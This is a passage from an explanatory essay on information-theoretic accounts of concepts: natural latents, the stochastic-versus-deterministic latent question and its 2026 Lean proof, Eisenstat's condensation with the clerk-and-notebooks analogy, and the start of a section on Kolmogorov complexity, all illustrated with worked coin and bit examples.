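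In the noisy copy, all four combinations of bits are possible, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from each bit separately. Wentworth and Lorell note that the same is true of any distribution that gives every combination a positive probability. Such a distribution has an exact natural latent only if the observables are independent, and the latent is then a constant.

Information theorists had studied both conditions decades earlier as ways to measure what two variables have in common. Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy of a variable that we can compute from either observable alone. The documentation for dit, an information theory software package, describes it as a game. Each player sees one variable, and without communicating, the players must all write down the same symbol every time while making the symbols as varied as possible. Wyner common information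 is the least information about the observables that a mediator can carry. In *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (2016), Braun, Jain and colleagues credit this measure to Wyner's 1975 work.

Mutual information always lies between the two. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) calls the result a sandwich, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. For the copied bit, they separate as soon as there is any noise:

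| Copying errors | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

The players can agree on a whole bit if the copy is perfect, but on nothing if it is wrong once in a hundred times. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) concludes that exact natural latents are "measure-zero objects", meaning that a randomly chosen distribution has zero probability of having one. In its example, two people watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. "What's in the room?" should be the natural latent, but any noise in the pictures prevents it from being an exact one.

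So the exact theory covers hardly any real cases, and applying it to the rest depends on how large the errors are. But the errors change gradually with the noise. At 1% noise, if we take the first bit as the latent variable, the second bit leaves only 0.081 bits of it undetermined.

Repetition helps even more. In the first section, a friend drew two coins from a bag, and coins from the heads bag landed heads nine times in ten. The bag is an exact mediator, but each coin leaves 0.469 bits of it undetermined, so the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing for a variable with only 1 bit of entropy. If the friend instead draws eighteen coins and shows nine to Alice and nine to Bob, the majority in either set indicates the wrong bag less than once in a thousand times. Each set leaves at most about 0.01 bits of the bag undetermined, so the bag is now a good natural latent. Temperature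 is a good natural latent for the same reason, because even a small chunk of gas contains an enormous number of molecules.

### Testing a candidate concept

To test a concept, we can follow four steps:

1. Choose observables that the other agent could also measure and would predict in the same way.
2. Group them into two or three chunks.
3. Measure how much the chunks still share once the concept's value is known, and how much of the concept each chunk leaves undetermined.
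4. Add the redundancy errors for two chunks to the mediation error that the other agent's latent variable might have. The total bounds how many bits of the concept could be lost in translation.

The grouping matters because the proven bounds get worse as the number of observables grows. One roll of a die gives very little information about how the die is loaded, so the bias isn't redundant over 1,000 separate rolls. It is much closer to redundant over two groups, the first 500 rolls and the last 500. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that we need redundancy over only two or three variables to show that two agents' latents match, so we can merge the observables into two or three groups and still show this.

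It also helps to compare the errors with how much information the chunks share. Two flips of Carol's coin share only 0.08 bits, so a constant passes with a mediation error of 0.08 bits, though it isn't a useful concept. Wentworth and Lorell give two flips as an example with no good natural latent, because two flips are too few to estimate the coin's bias precisely.

Carol's two batches of 1,000 share about 3.9 bits. The exact bias fails the redundancy condition, because no finite number of flips can determine a real number. She has to round, and these are the results if she does so using the first batch:

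| What Carol records | Left unmediated | Undetermined by the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the share of heads | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Which hundredth contains it | under 0.05 | 2.8 |

Coarser records are easier to agree on but explain less. More flips don't remove this trade-off. With a million flips per batch, the error in the second column for tenths drops to 0.014 bits, but the error in the first column rises to more than 5.5 bits, because the batches now agree on further decimal places that the record leaves out. Wentworth and Lorell say that the bias is a natural latent "to reasonable precision", but what counts as reasonable depends on how much of the agreement between the batches the two agents need to explain.

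If Carol recorded the exact total number of heads across both batches, she would leave 5.1 bits unmediated, which is worse than recording nothing. Anyone who knows the total and the count for the first batch can subtract to get the count for the second, so the record creates a dependence between the batches instead of removing one. Wentworth and Lorell warn against the same mistake with dice, and say that the subtlest errors in using natural latents tend to come from the last few digits of such totals.

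### Latents that the observables don't determine

Wentworth and Lorell's original definition was weaker. It required only that neither observable add information about Λ once the other is known, not that each determine Λ, so the redundancy errors were I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁). They call a mediator a stochastic natural latent if it meets this condition, and a deterministic natural latent if it meets the stricter one.

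A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of latent. Suppose your bathroom mirror fogs up and your goose pimples disappear at the same temperature. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, you learn nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin, and vice versa. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is above or below the point where both change.

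Stochastic latents are easier to find in data but make worse concepts. A stochastic natural latent remains one if we add an unrelated die roll to it, so Alice's and Bob's latents might contain different noise and fail to determine each other. We would therefore like every stochastic natural latent to have a deterministic one nearby. In the exact case it does, because the shared value f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) can always serve as the deterministic latent. Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize in April 2025 for a proof that this also holds for approximate latents, and published their own proof that August.

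The proof was wrong in a step that replaced the latent variable with a fresh sample, drawn using only one of the observables. This replacement was supposed to make the redundancy errors only slightly worse. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen recount that they set out to understand the proof and tighten its bound, and found after about 20 hours of work that the step could fail. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the errors could grow without limit. The main translation theorem still holds, because it assumes deterministic redundancy. But Wentworth and Lorell had relied on the proof when they said that this assumption lost no generality, and they withdraw that claim in the online version of their paper.

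*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired the faulty step for a different measure of error, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, but left the original question open. Harwood and Gillen then searched numerically for cases in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. For pairs of two-valued observables, the deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one's, and a search over three-valued observables found nothing reliably worse. The noisy copy fits this pattern. The hidden bit in the earlier table has stochastic errors of 0, 0.171 and 0.171, for a total of 0.342. Taking the first bit as the latent gives a total of 0.469, about 1.4 times as much.

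A valid proof was found in August 2026, and the original post now has a note about it. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and large language models did much of the work. It shows that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of the stochastic one. The failed proof had claimed a factor of 9. The first valid value of C was 1,771, which contributors soon reduced to 96. They also found that C must be at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst cases.

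The 2025 claim therefore holds, but not as Wentworth and Lorell first proved it, and the guarantee is still weak in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 allows up to 0.96 bits of error in the deterministic latent. The true factor is probably much smaller, though nobody has proved this.

The result can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors larger by at most a fixed factor. In the noisy copy example, a latent that reveals the first bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank leaves 0.526 bits unmediated and has a redundancy error of 0.0047. A constant latent leaves 0.531 bits unmediated, slightly too many to qualify, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 in total, about 100 times as large. Making the stochastic latent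 blank more often makes this ratio arbitrarily large. The theorem avoids this problem because it bounds only the sum of the errors, so the deterministic latent can have slightly more mediation error in exchange for much less redundancy error.

### What the agents must already share

Alice and Bob have to divide the world into the same observables before the test, and the division can change the result. If the observables are the positions of the two particles from the last section, the natural latent is the complete state of the pair, because each position reveals the other. If the observables are the particles' midpoint and displacement, which are independent, the natural latent is a constant. Both divisions describe the same four worlds with the same probabilities.

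Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separate regions of space or moments of time, though the theorem doesn't require it. This is a sensible default for agents with bodies and sensors, and Alice can also check whether a concept stays natural when she divides the world in other ways. But the default leaves open how large the regions should be. Alice can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" fails the test if the observables are atoms and may pass if they are larger pieces of the animal. If she needs to know what a dog is to choose the pieces, the test can't be the source of her concept, though she can still use it to check whether the concept will translate.

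The assumption about Bob can also fail. In the copying model from the first section, there was no bag, and the second coin tended to land the same way up as the first. If Bob uses this model, he has no mediating latent variable, unless we count the first coin as one. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a good generative model normally aims to explain the interactions between observables. This seems fair for scientific theories, but an agent that only needs good predictions might not try to explain those interactions.

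### Tiny mixtures

Alice and Bob also have to give the observables the same probabilities. In practice they would have learned from different experiences, so their predictions would agree only roughly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which a small disagreement makes a large difference to their natural latents.

Suppose a communication channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, but assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken and the output being unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken, and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in a message.

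For Alice, the entire message is a natural latent. The output fails to determine it only if the channel is broken, which adds about a billionth of a bit to the error. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with an error of about the same size. Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the message, while Bob's contains none. With longer messages and smaller mixtures, both errors can be as close to zero as we like while the gap between the latents grows exponentially compared with the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

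How much this matters depends on whether Alice and Bob count as nearly agreeing. Fifty bits is a lot of evidence. After seeing one message go through correctly, Bob would be practically certain that the channel works and would have the same natural latent as Alice. Several commenters on the post think that an account of concepts ought to allow such jumps. A short paper describing one decisive experiment can make neuroscientists adopt a different theory of the brain, and with it a different set of concepts. Another commenter suggests that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis about the channel and weigh the hypotheses against each other, rather than derive one latent variable from the mixture.

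The post considers several repairs. One is to construct the latent by resampling, drawing new values for each observable given the others. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the message, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent implies. A bound of this kind holds in general, though it weakens as the number of observables increases. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* takes another approach, showing that if a latent variable remains natural however we weight the hypotheses in a mixture, it is natural under each of them separately. Alice could therefore restrict herself to concepts that would remain natural if she changed her mind about the channel. This would exclude the whole message, so she may have to give up the concepts that are most useful if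 she is right.

### Information that only some observables share

Many concepts concern only part of what an agent observes. Suppose a and b are independent random bits. The first observable reveals a, the second reveals both, and the third reveals b. Only a constant is redundant over all three observables, because the first and third are independent. But a constant isn't a mediator, so the three together have no natural latent.

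We can still find both bits by grouping the observables in different ways. Bit a is an exact natural latent when we compare the first observable with the other two combined, and b is one when we compare the third with the other two. We can easily try every grouping of three observables, but thirty can be divided into two groups in more than 500 million ways, and different groupings may give latents that overlap. The translation theorem applies to each of these latents separately and provides no rule for combining them into a single ontology.

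## Sorting information into many concepts: condensation

The last section ended with two independent bits, a and b, each of which is a natural latent for a different grouping of three observables. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) gives a way to combine such latents into a single ontology. Here it keeps two latent variables, a for the first and second observables and b for the second and third.

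Eisenstat scores a whole system of latent variables, rather than each one separately, by how much information an agent would have to look up to answer its questions.

### The clerk and the notebooks

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Guests bring questions from a fixed list. The clerks haven't memorised the answers, so they rely on notebooks, each tagged with the one or more questions it helps to answer. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The clerk can then follow any instructions in the notebooks perfectly and without effort. The system is judged only by the total amount of text the clerk fetches, and less is better.

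Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains differential equations, the clerk fetches the explanation twice for a guest who asks both questions. If one big notebook covers everything, a guest who asks only about fluids gets the population dynamics as well. The clerk fetches the least when differential equations have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects.

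Ordinary compression aims to make the whole record as short as possible. Someone who compresses a bird-watching diary usually has to decompress all of it to find out which birds came to the feeder on one morning. Eisenstat's scoring instead favours sorting the diary into pieces that someone can use separately.

### Givens, latents and scores

In Eisenstat's paper, the questions are the given variables X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables. A given variable need not be directly observable and may be a concept the agent already has.

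Each non-empty set S of givens has a latent variable Y_S, which contributes to the givens in S and to no others. Two givens have three possible latents (Y₁, Y₂ and Y₁₂), and three givens have seven. Many of these latents will usually be constants, which carry no information. The only requirement is that the latents contributing to each given together determine its value.

Let Q be the set of questions that a guest asks. The clerk fetches every Y_S whose set S overlaps Q. The simple score for Q is the sum of the entropies of these latents. The conditioned score makes use of the fact that some notebooks always arrive together:

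conditioned score of Q = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T for which T contains S and at least one more given),

where the sum covers every S that overlaps Q. If S overlaps Q, then so does any larger set that contains S, so the clerk always has those notebooks to hand when reading Y_S.

In the example of the two bent coins from the first section, the givens are the coins' faces. We can let Y₁₂ be the bag the coins came from, and Y₁ and Y₂ be the faces. For a question about the first coin, the simple score is 2 bits, 1 for the bag and 1 for the face. The conditioned score is only 1.47 bits, because the face has 0.47 bits of entropy once we know the bag. We could also reduce the simple score to 1.47 bits by replacing the face in Y₁ with whether the coin landed on its bag's favoured side. This variable is independent of the bag and has 0.47 bits of entropy by itself.

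Neither score can be lower than the entropy of the answers, H(X_Q), since the clerk must be able to work out the answers. A system of latents is a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of questions. If its simple score does too, the condensation is called simply perfect. A perfect condensation is best for every guest, so we don't need to know how often guests ask each question. When no perfect condensation exists, the best arrangement can depend on those frequencies.

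### Sharing too much or too little

Suppose there are two questions. The answer to each consists of a fair bit A, which they share, and a fair bit of its own. Each answer has 2 bits of entropy, and the two together have 3. We can compare three arrangements:

| Notebooks | Cost of one question | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| A with both tags, and each private bit with one tag | 2 | 3 |
| One big notebook with both tags | 3 | 3 |
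| One notebook per question | 2 | 4 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 |

Only the arrangement with a separate notebook for A is perfect. With one notebook per question, the clerk fetches A twice whenever a guest asks both questions. A commenter on Demski's review claims that this arrangement is always perfect. The claim is wrong here, but it would be true if guests could ask only one question at a time, or if the answers were independent. The theory therefore needs guests who ask several questions together.

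The tags matter as well as the contents. In an example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three more flips each determine a word from two options for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The data contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

| Notebooks | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
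|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in full | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic with tags 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic with tags 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

When the topic lacks the tag for word 1, the notebook for that word has to repeat the topic. The score is then too high for exactly those guests who ask about word 1 along with another word. We can therefore use the scores to detect that a concept has the wrong scope, even if the concept itself is sensible.

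### When a perfect condensation exists

The excess cost of a set of questions Q, meaning the conditioned score minus H(X_Q), has two parts:

excess = H(fetched latents | answers) + D(P‖P′).

The conditional entropy measures how much information the clerk fetches beyond what the answers reveal. The KL divergence compares P, the joint distribution of the fetched latents, with P′, the distribution we get by letting each latent depend only on the latents that have all its tags and at least one more. It measures duplication, which is information that two notebooks share but that doesn't come from a notebook above them both.

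This follows in two steps. The conditioned score exceeds the joint entropy of the fetched latents by D(P‖P′), because it adds up their entropies as if P′ were the true distribution. That joint entropy exceeds H(X_Q) by the conditional entropy of the fetched latents given X_Q, because the latents determine the answers. In the example with the shared bit, the big notebook has an excess of 1 bit for a single question, all of it unneeded information. With one notebook per question, the excess is 1 bit for both questions together, because the shared bit is duplicated.

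Neither part can be negative, so a condensation is perfect only if both are zero for every set of questions. Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 says when this happens. There are two conditions, in addition to the requirement that the latents determine the givens:

- Every latent is a function of each single given variable that it contributes to.
- The latents form a Bayes net in which the parents of each latent are the latents with all its tags and at least one more.

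With two givens, this means that Y₁₂ is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Y₁₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the same condition for an exact natural latent to exist. Perfect condensations are therefore as fragile as exact natural latents, and the two bent coins don't have one.

Demski stresses that latents may come from a larger probability space than the givens, so an agent can adopt concepts it couldn't have defined in its old terms. The theorem limits this freedom for a perfect condensation, because all its latents must be functions of the givens. The bag isn't a function of the two faces. They leave 0.26 bits of uncertainty about it, which is exactly the number of excess bits that result from including it when a guest asks about both coins.

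### Three bits with nothing to share

An obstacle can arise even without noise. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let X₃ be their XOR. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no two questions share any information that a notebook could hold. But any two bits determine the third, so the three together have only 2 bits of entropy.

| Notebooks | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
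| One per bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X₁ and X₂ together, with all three tags | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ with tags 1 and 3, X₂ with tags 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each arrangement gives at least one guest too much to read, and no other arrangement can avoid this. In a perfect condensation of three givens, the size of the notebook with all three tags would have to equal I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | X₃), known as the interaction information. Here it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, but a notebook can't have a negative size. Demski gives negative interaction information as the basic reason why some givens can't be perfectly condensed, even approximately.

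There may also be more than one best arrangement. The last one in the table derives X₃ from the other two bits, but an agent could instead derive X₁ or X₂. All three choices are equally good if guests are equally likely to ask each question. Two agents might then choose differently, and neither would have a reason to switch. Garrabrant's factored sets also don't pick out a preferred pair of bits in this case.

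### Why two good condensations agree

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15 shows that perfect condensations agree when they exist. Suppose Alice's latents Y and Bob's latents Z are both perfect condensations of the same givens. Then for any set of tags S, all of Alice's latents with at least those tags together determine all of Bob's latents with at least those tags, and vice versa.

The argument repeatedly uses the main theorem about natural latents, that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Alice has a latent R with tags 1, 2 and 3.

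1. Bob's notebooks with tag 1 determine X₁, and X₁ determines R because Alice's condensation is perfect. His notebooks with tag 2 also determine R, by way of X₂.
2. These two groups of notebooks are independent once we know the notebooks that belong to both, so Bob's notebooks with both tag 1 and tag 2 determine R.
3. The same step with tag 3 narrows this down to the notebooks with all three tags.

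The theorem matches each latent only in combination with the latents above it. In the example with the shared bit, Bob could replace the first private bit with its XOR with A. He would need the same number of bits and could still recover the original bit by looking at A. His private notebook would then be independent of Alice's, so neither would determine the other. But each agent's private notebook together with A would determine the same 2 bits. Eisenstat therefore regards a concept as a latent variable together with everything above it.

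If the condensations are imperfect, the errors from each step add up. For a latent R with m tags,

H(R | Bob's latents with all m tags) ≤ Σ H(R | Xᵢ) + Σ I,

where the first sum covers the m givens that R contributes to. The second has m − 1 terms, each of which measures how much two groups of Bob's notebooks still share once we know their overlap. For example, suppose the friend with the bags draws 27 coins from one bag and tosses them in three sets of nine. Each set leaves 0.0046 bits of the bag undetermined. If Alice's latent is the bag, Bob's shared latents leave at most 0.014 bits of it undetermined, plus any error in the independence of his own notebooks.

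Eisenstat's Theorem 6.8 is a more general bound of this kind. It lets us use groups of givens instead of single ones, so R only has to be recoverable from each group. We can also translate a concept into a slightly wider set of Bob's latents, in case some of the information has leaked into neighbouring notebooks. (Kirchner cites the exact and approximate agreement theorems as 4.15 and 5.8.)

The bound can grow large for concepts with many tags, because each given adds terms to it. If a concept contributes to a thousand givens and each leaves 0.01 bits of the concept undetermined, the first sum alone is 10 bits. For such a concept we need to choose a few informative groups of givens.

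### Points in clusters

In March 2026, researchers compared several ways to model a set of 36 points in the plane. The points always form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters fall into two groups whose members have nearby centres.

We could predict each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. If a guest asks about all 36 points, the clerk then fetches exactly the minimum amount of information. But the last point is encoded only in relation to the others, so the clerk has to fetch all of them even if a guest asks about that point alone. Another option is a neural network that turns a single list of random numbers into all 36 points. The clerk then has to fetch the whole list for every question, however small.

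The best model they tried has a variable for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre, and one for whether the clusters are round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Each point also has its own random variation. The tags follow from this structure, since a cluster's centre contributes to the points in that cluster, a group's centre to the points in both its clusters, and the shape to every point. For most sets of questions, the cost is close to the minimum.

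It isn't exactly the minimum, because the points a guest asks about don't fully determine the centres and the shape. One point locates its cluster's centre fairly well but provides much less evidence about the shape, so the shape could add up to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits when a guest asks about one point. Condensation therefore works best for concepts that we can identify from a single example. This seems to fit "dog" better than "fair coin", since we can usually recognise a dog from one photograph but need many tosses to tell whether a coin is fair.

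### From natural latents to condensations and back

The same researchers proved several results connecting the two theories. One is that any natural latent yields a condensation. To construct it, we give the natural latent every tag, put each observable in its own notebook, and leave all the other notebooks empty. If the natural latent's mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, the condensation's excess cost is at most 2ε for any set of questions.

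In the other direction, we start with an approximate condensation, choose any subset of the givens, and combine all the latents that contribute to more than one given in the subset. The result is a mediator, and we can recover it from the subset even if we leave out any one given. This condition is weaker than redundancy, where a single given is enough.

An example with two bits, a and b, shows the difference. A notebook for a with tags 1 and 2 and a notebook for b with tags 2 and 3 are a perfect condensation of the three observables. Combining the two notebooks gives the pair (a, b). Any two of the observables determine the pair, but the first observable alone doesn't, because it contains no information about b.

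We get a natural latent in the full sense when the subset has no finer structure, meaning that almost everything its members share is in notebooks tagged with all of them. This holds for {X₁, X₂}, whose natural latent is a, but not for {X₁, X₂, X₃}. One condensation can therefore contain many natural latents, each for a different part of what the agent knows.

The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent of the same observables, we can turn both into perfect condensations by the method above. Each natural latent has every tag, so no other latent can have more, and each agent's natural latent therefore determines the other's without information from other notebooks.

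Condensation also includes information that the theory of natural latents leaves out. If the givens are separate tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the bias goes into a notebook with every tag, and each toss's result goes into a notebook with one tag. These single-tag notebooks can't be natural latents because they contain only what the givens don't share, but an agent still needs them to answer its questions.

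### Almost perfect condensation

Requiring every concept to be recoverable from a single given variable rules out many reasonable concepts. Suppose the friend draws 100 coins from one bag, and every coin's face is a separate given. Including the bag among the latents has these costs in bits:

| Coins in the question | Minimum | Notebooks for the bag and each coin | Notebooks for each coin only |
|---|---|---|---|
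| 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 3 |
| 9 | 5.22 | 5.22 | 9 |

The bag is worth including for guests who ask about several coins, but it is a waste for a guest who asks about only one, so it fails the strict test. We could avoid this by merging the coins into sets of nine, but then someone would have to choose the sets.

In July 2026, Eisenstat set out a condition that allows for such cases, which he calls almost perfect condensation. It has three parts:

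- Size: only a limited number of the latents are not constant.
- Reconstruction: there is a number k such that we can recover a latent, with an error of at most ε bits, from any set of givens that includes more than k of those it contributes to.
- Markov: take any two groups of latents where each group includes, for every latent in it, all the latents above that one. Once we know the latents that belong to both groups, the groups share at most ε bits of information.

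Any nine coins leave only 0.0046 bits of uncertainty about the bag, so it meets the reconstruction condition with k = 8 and ε = 0.005, and we no longer have to choose the nine in advance.

How closely two such condensations correspond depends on how much the tags differ between latents within each one. Eisenstat calls a condensation well separated if, for any two latents, at least one has more than k tags that the other lacks. (He exempts latents with a single tag.) If both agents' condensations are well separated, their latents should match one to one. If only Alice's is, Bob's latents should fall into groups that match hers. If neither is, each agent's latents should still be recoverable from a few of the other's. Eisenstat says theorems of this kind can be proved, but he describes them informally and would like to see more natural examples.

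His own example is a set of dice, each with a different unknown bias. Each given variable is the sum of the rolls of two dice. No single sum reveals either bias, but with enough sums we can work out how each die is loaded. The tags of a die are the sums it contributes to, so the example requires that no two dice contribute to nearly the same sums.

Further work has linked these conditions to the conditioned score. A low excess for every set of questions implies both the reconstruction condition and the Markov condition, because one part of the excess measures what we can't reconstruct and the other measures dependence between notebooks. The converse requires a stronger reconstruction condition, in which the questions a guest actually asks are enough to recover the latents that the clerk fetches. The ordinary condition isn't enough. In the example of the 100 coins, we can recover the bag from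 any nine coins, yet the excess for a single coin is 0.47 bits.

### Concepts without a clear scale

Eisenstat gives several cases that almost perfect condensation doesn't yet handle well. One is a random walk, in which someone moves one step left or right with equal probability at each moment. The givens are the positions at each moment. We can build latents by picking a moment near the middle and recording the position then. This splits the walk into two parts, which are independent once we know that position, and we can divide each part again in the same way.

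The independence is exact wherever we make the cuts, so two agents who cut at different moments can both satisfy the Markov condition, but their latents won't match one to one. Suppose Alice records the position after 500 steps, while Bob's records include the positions after 480 and 520. Our guess at the position Alice recorded would typically be off by about 22 steps without Bob's records and about 3 with them. Each of Alice's latents therefore depends almost entirely on a few of Bob's at a similar scale, and Eisenstat asks whether we can hope for anything better.

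The Ising model of a magnet has the same difficulty in two dimensions. Each point on a grid is up or down, and neighbours tend to agree. Near a critical temperature, the grid contains large regions pointing one way, with smaller islands pointing the other way inside them, and still smaller islands inside those. Physicists describe such systems with coarse variables that summarise blocks of the grid, and they can choose the blocks in different ways. The existing theorems don't settle how closely the variables from different choices have to correspond.

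The problem also arises with ordinary objects. Suppose the givens are the colours of many points in a picture of a tree. One latent describes the tree's overall shape and another the details of a branch. To keep the two concepts separate, we would like to recover the tree's shape from points outside the branch. But if the branch is large, leaving out its points makes us less certain about the tree's shape. The theory works if branches are much smaller than trees, but many branches aren't.

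Eisenstat suggests replacing the count of givens with a measure of how well they cover the object. A hundred points in one corner of a tree reveal less about its shape than a hundred scattered ones, but both sets count equally under the reconstruction condition. A rule such as "every part of the tree is within 10 centimetres of an observed point" might be better. Someone would still have to justify the rule, and Eisenstat notes that the result would be more satisfying if the data also determined which rule to use.

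### Free computation and the retrieval rule

One of Demski's two objections to condensation as a model of thought is that it ignores how much computation it takes to answer a question. Suppose one question asks for a large number and another asks for its prime factors. The number determines its factors, so the clerk needs only one notebook to answer both. But writing down the factors would make the second question faster to answer. Condensation doesn't account for this benefit, and many useful concepts may be shortcuts of this kind.

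His other objection is that the retrieval rule is artificial. Real clerks don't have to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. They could read some instructions first and then decide what else they need. It also isn't obvious why a guest should ask several questions, when "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as one. But if we drop the rule, the problem becomes trivial, because we can write a separate notebook for every possible request and fetch only that one, with no need for shared concepts.

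Demski suggests that penalising storage might restore the incentive to share. In the example with the shared bit, separate notebooks for "first question", "second question" and "both" take up 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits. The arrangement with one shared notebook takes up only 3, and retrieval takes the same number of bits either way. Any perfect condensation also minimises both storage and retrieval, because its total size equals the entropy of all the givens together. The objection is therefore less serious where a perfect condensation exists.

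The retrieval rule matters more where no good solution exists. If a clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, the XOR example would have a good solution. We could keep one notebook for each of the three bits, and a clerk who needed all three could fetch any two and work out the third. Each request would then require fetching as few bits as possible, but we would have to store 3 bits instead of 2. Some of the theory's failures may come from the retrieval rule rather than the data, although the agreement theorems also depend on that rule.

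Another difficulty is that real notebooks can't always be as short as the theoretical limits. If the weather is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or rainy, each day contains 1.58 bits of information. Five days have 243 possible records, which fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 bits per day. But then no bit belongs to any particular day, and someone who wants to know about Tuesday has to fetch all eight. If we give each day its own 2 bits, we can look up Tuesday separately, but the whole record grows to 10 bits. Compression can get close to Shannon's limits because it can pack many days together, which condensation is meant to avoid.

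Finding a good condensation is also hard. Kirchner points out that Eisenstat's paper explains how to recognise one but gives no algorithm for producing it. The number of possible sets of tags roughly doubles with each additional given, reaching about 69 billion for the 36 points in clusters. In that example, people who already knew how the clusters came about did most of the work.

### Relevance and the choice of questions

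In January 2026, Demski returned to the idea that a good representation lets us answer typical questions at a glance, a property he calls local relevance. We can tell whether a number is negative by checking for a minus sign, and read someone's age from one line of an identity card. To judge the mood of a party or the quality of a painting, however, we have to combine many small cues. Demski suggests that people have this difference in mind when they call a representation "symbolic". In condensation, the agent uses tags like a library's card catalogue, to find which pieces of information are relevant to a question. He thinks researchers could improve on the theory by looking for scores that capture local relevance better, especially scores with a more realistic practical justification.

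What counts as relevant depends on the questions, which the theory takes as given. As with natural latents, the two particles from earlier get different concepts under different descriptions. The perfect condensation is one shared notebook if the questions are about their positions, and two separate notebooks if the questions are about their midpoint and displacement. Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme, which is partly why Eisenstat uses the term "givens" rather than "observables".

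Two agents need to have the same questions and assign similar probabilities to the answers, but they don't have to know the answers to the same ones. Any natural latent yields a condensation, so the communication channel example applies here too. Alice's shared notebook contains a million bits and Bob's is empty, yet both have almost no excess cost by their own probabilities.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to call concepts intersubjective, meaning that different agents can share them even if no representation is correct for everyone. Demski replies that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to translation. But those conditions include the list of questions and the probabilities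 of their answers. The theorems leave little room for disagreement between agents who share both. An agent interested in other questions could have quite different concepts without making a mistake.

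## Defining concepts for a single body of data: programs and description length

Natural latents and condensations both start from a probability distribution, but an agent sees only one world. A historian has a single record of the French Revolution, and it's unclear what the entropy of that record would be. Algorithmic information theory avoids the problem by measuring the information in a single string of bits as the length of the shortest program that prints it. Researchers have begun to rebuild both theories on this basis.

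### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is the photographic negative of y, then K(x | y) is tiny even when K(x) is large.

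These quantities behave much like entropy and conditional entropy, though less exactly. Entropies satisfy H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X). For programs, *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) states that K(x, y) equals K(x) + K(y | x) only up to some multiple of the logarithm of the strings' total length. For a megabyte of data, that logarithm is about 23 bits, which is small compared with a concept that takes thousands of bits to write down, but much larger than the one bit needed to choose between two bags of coins.

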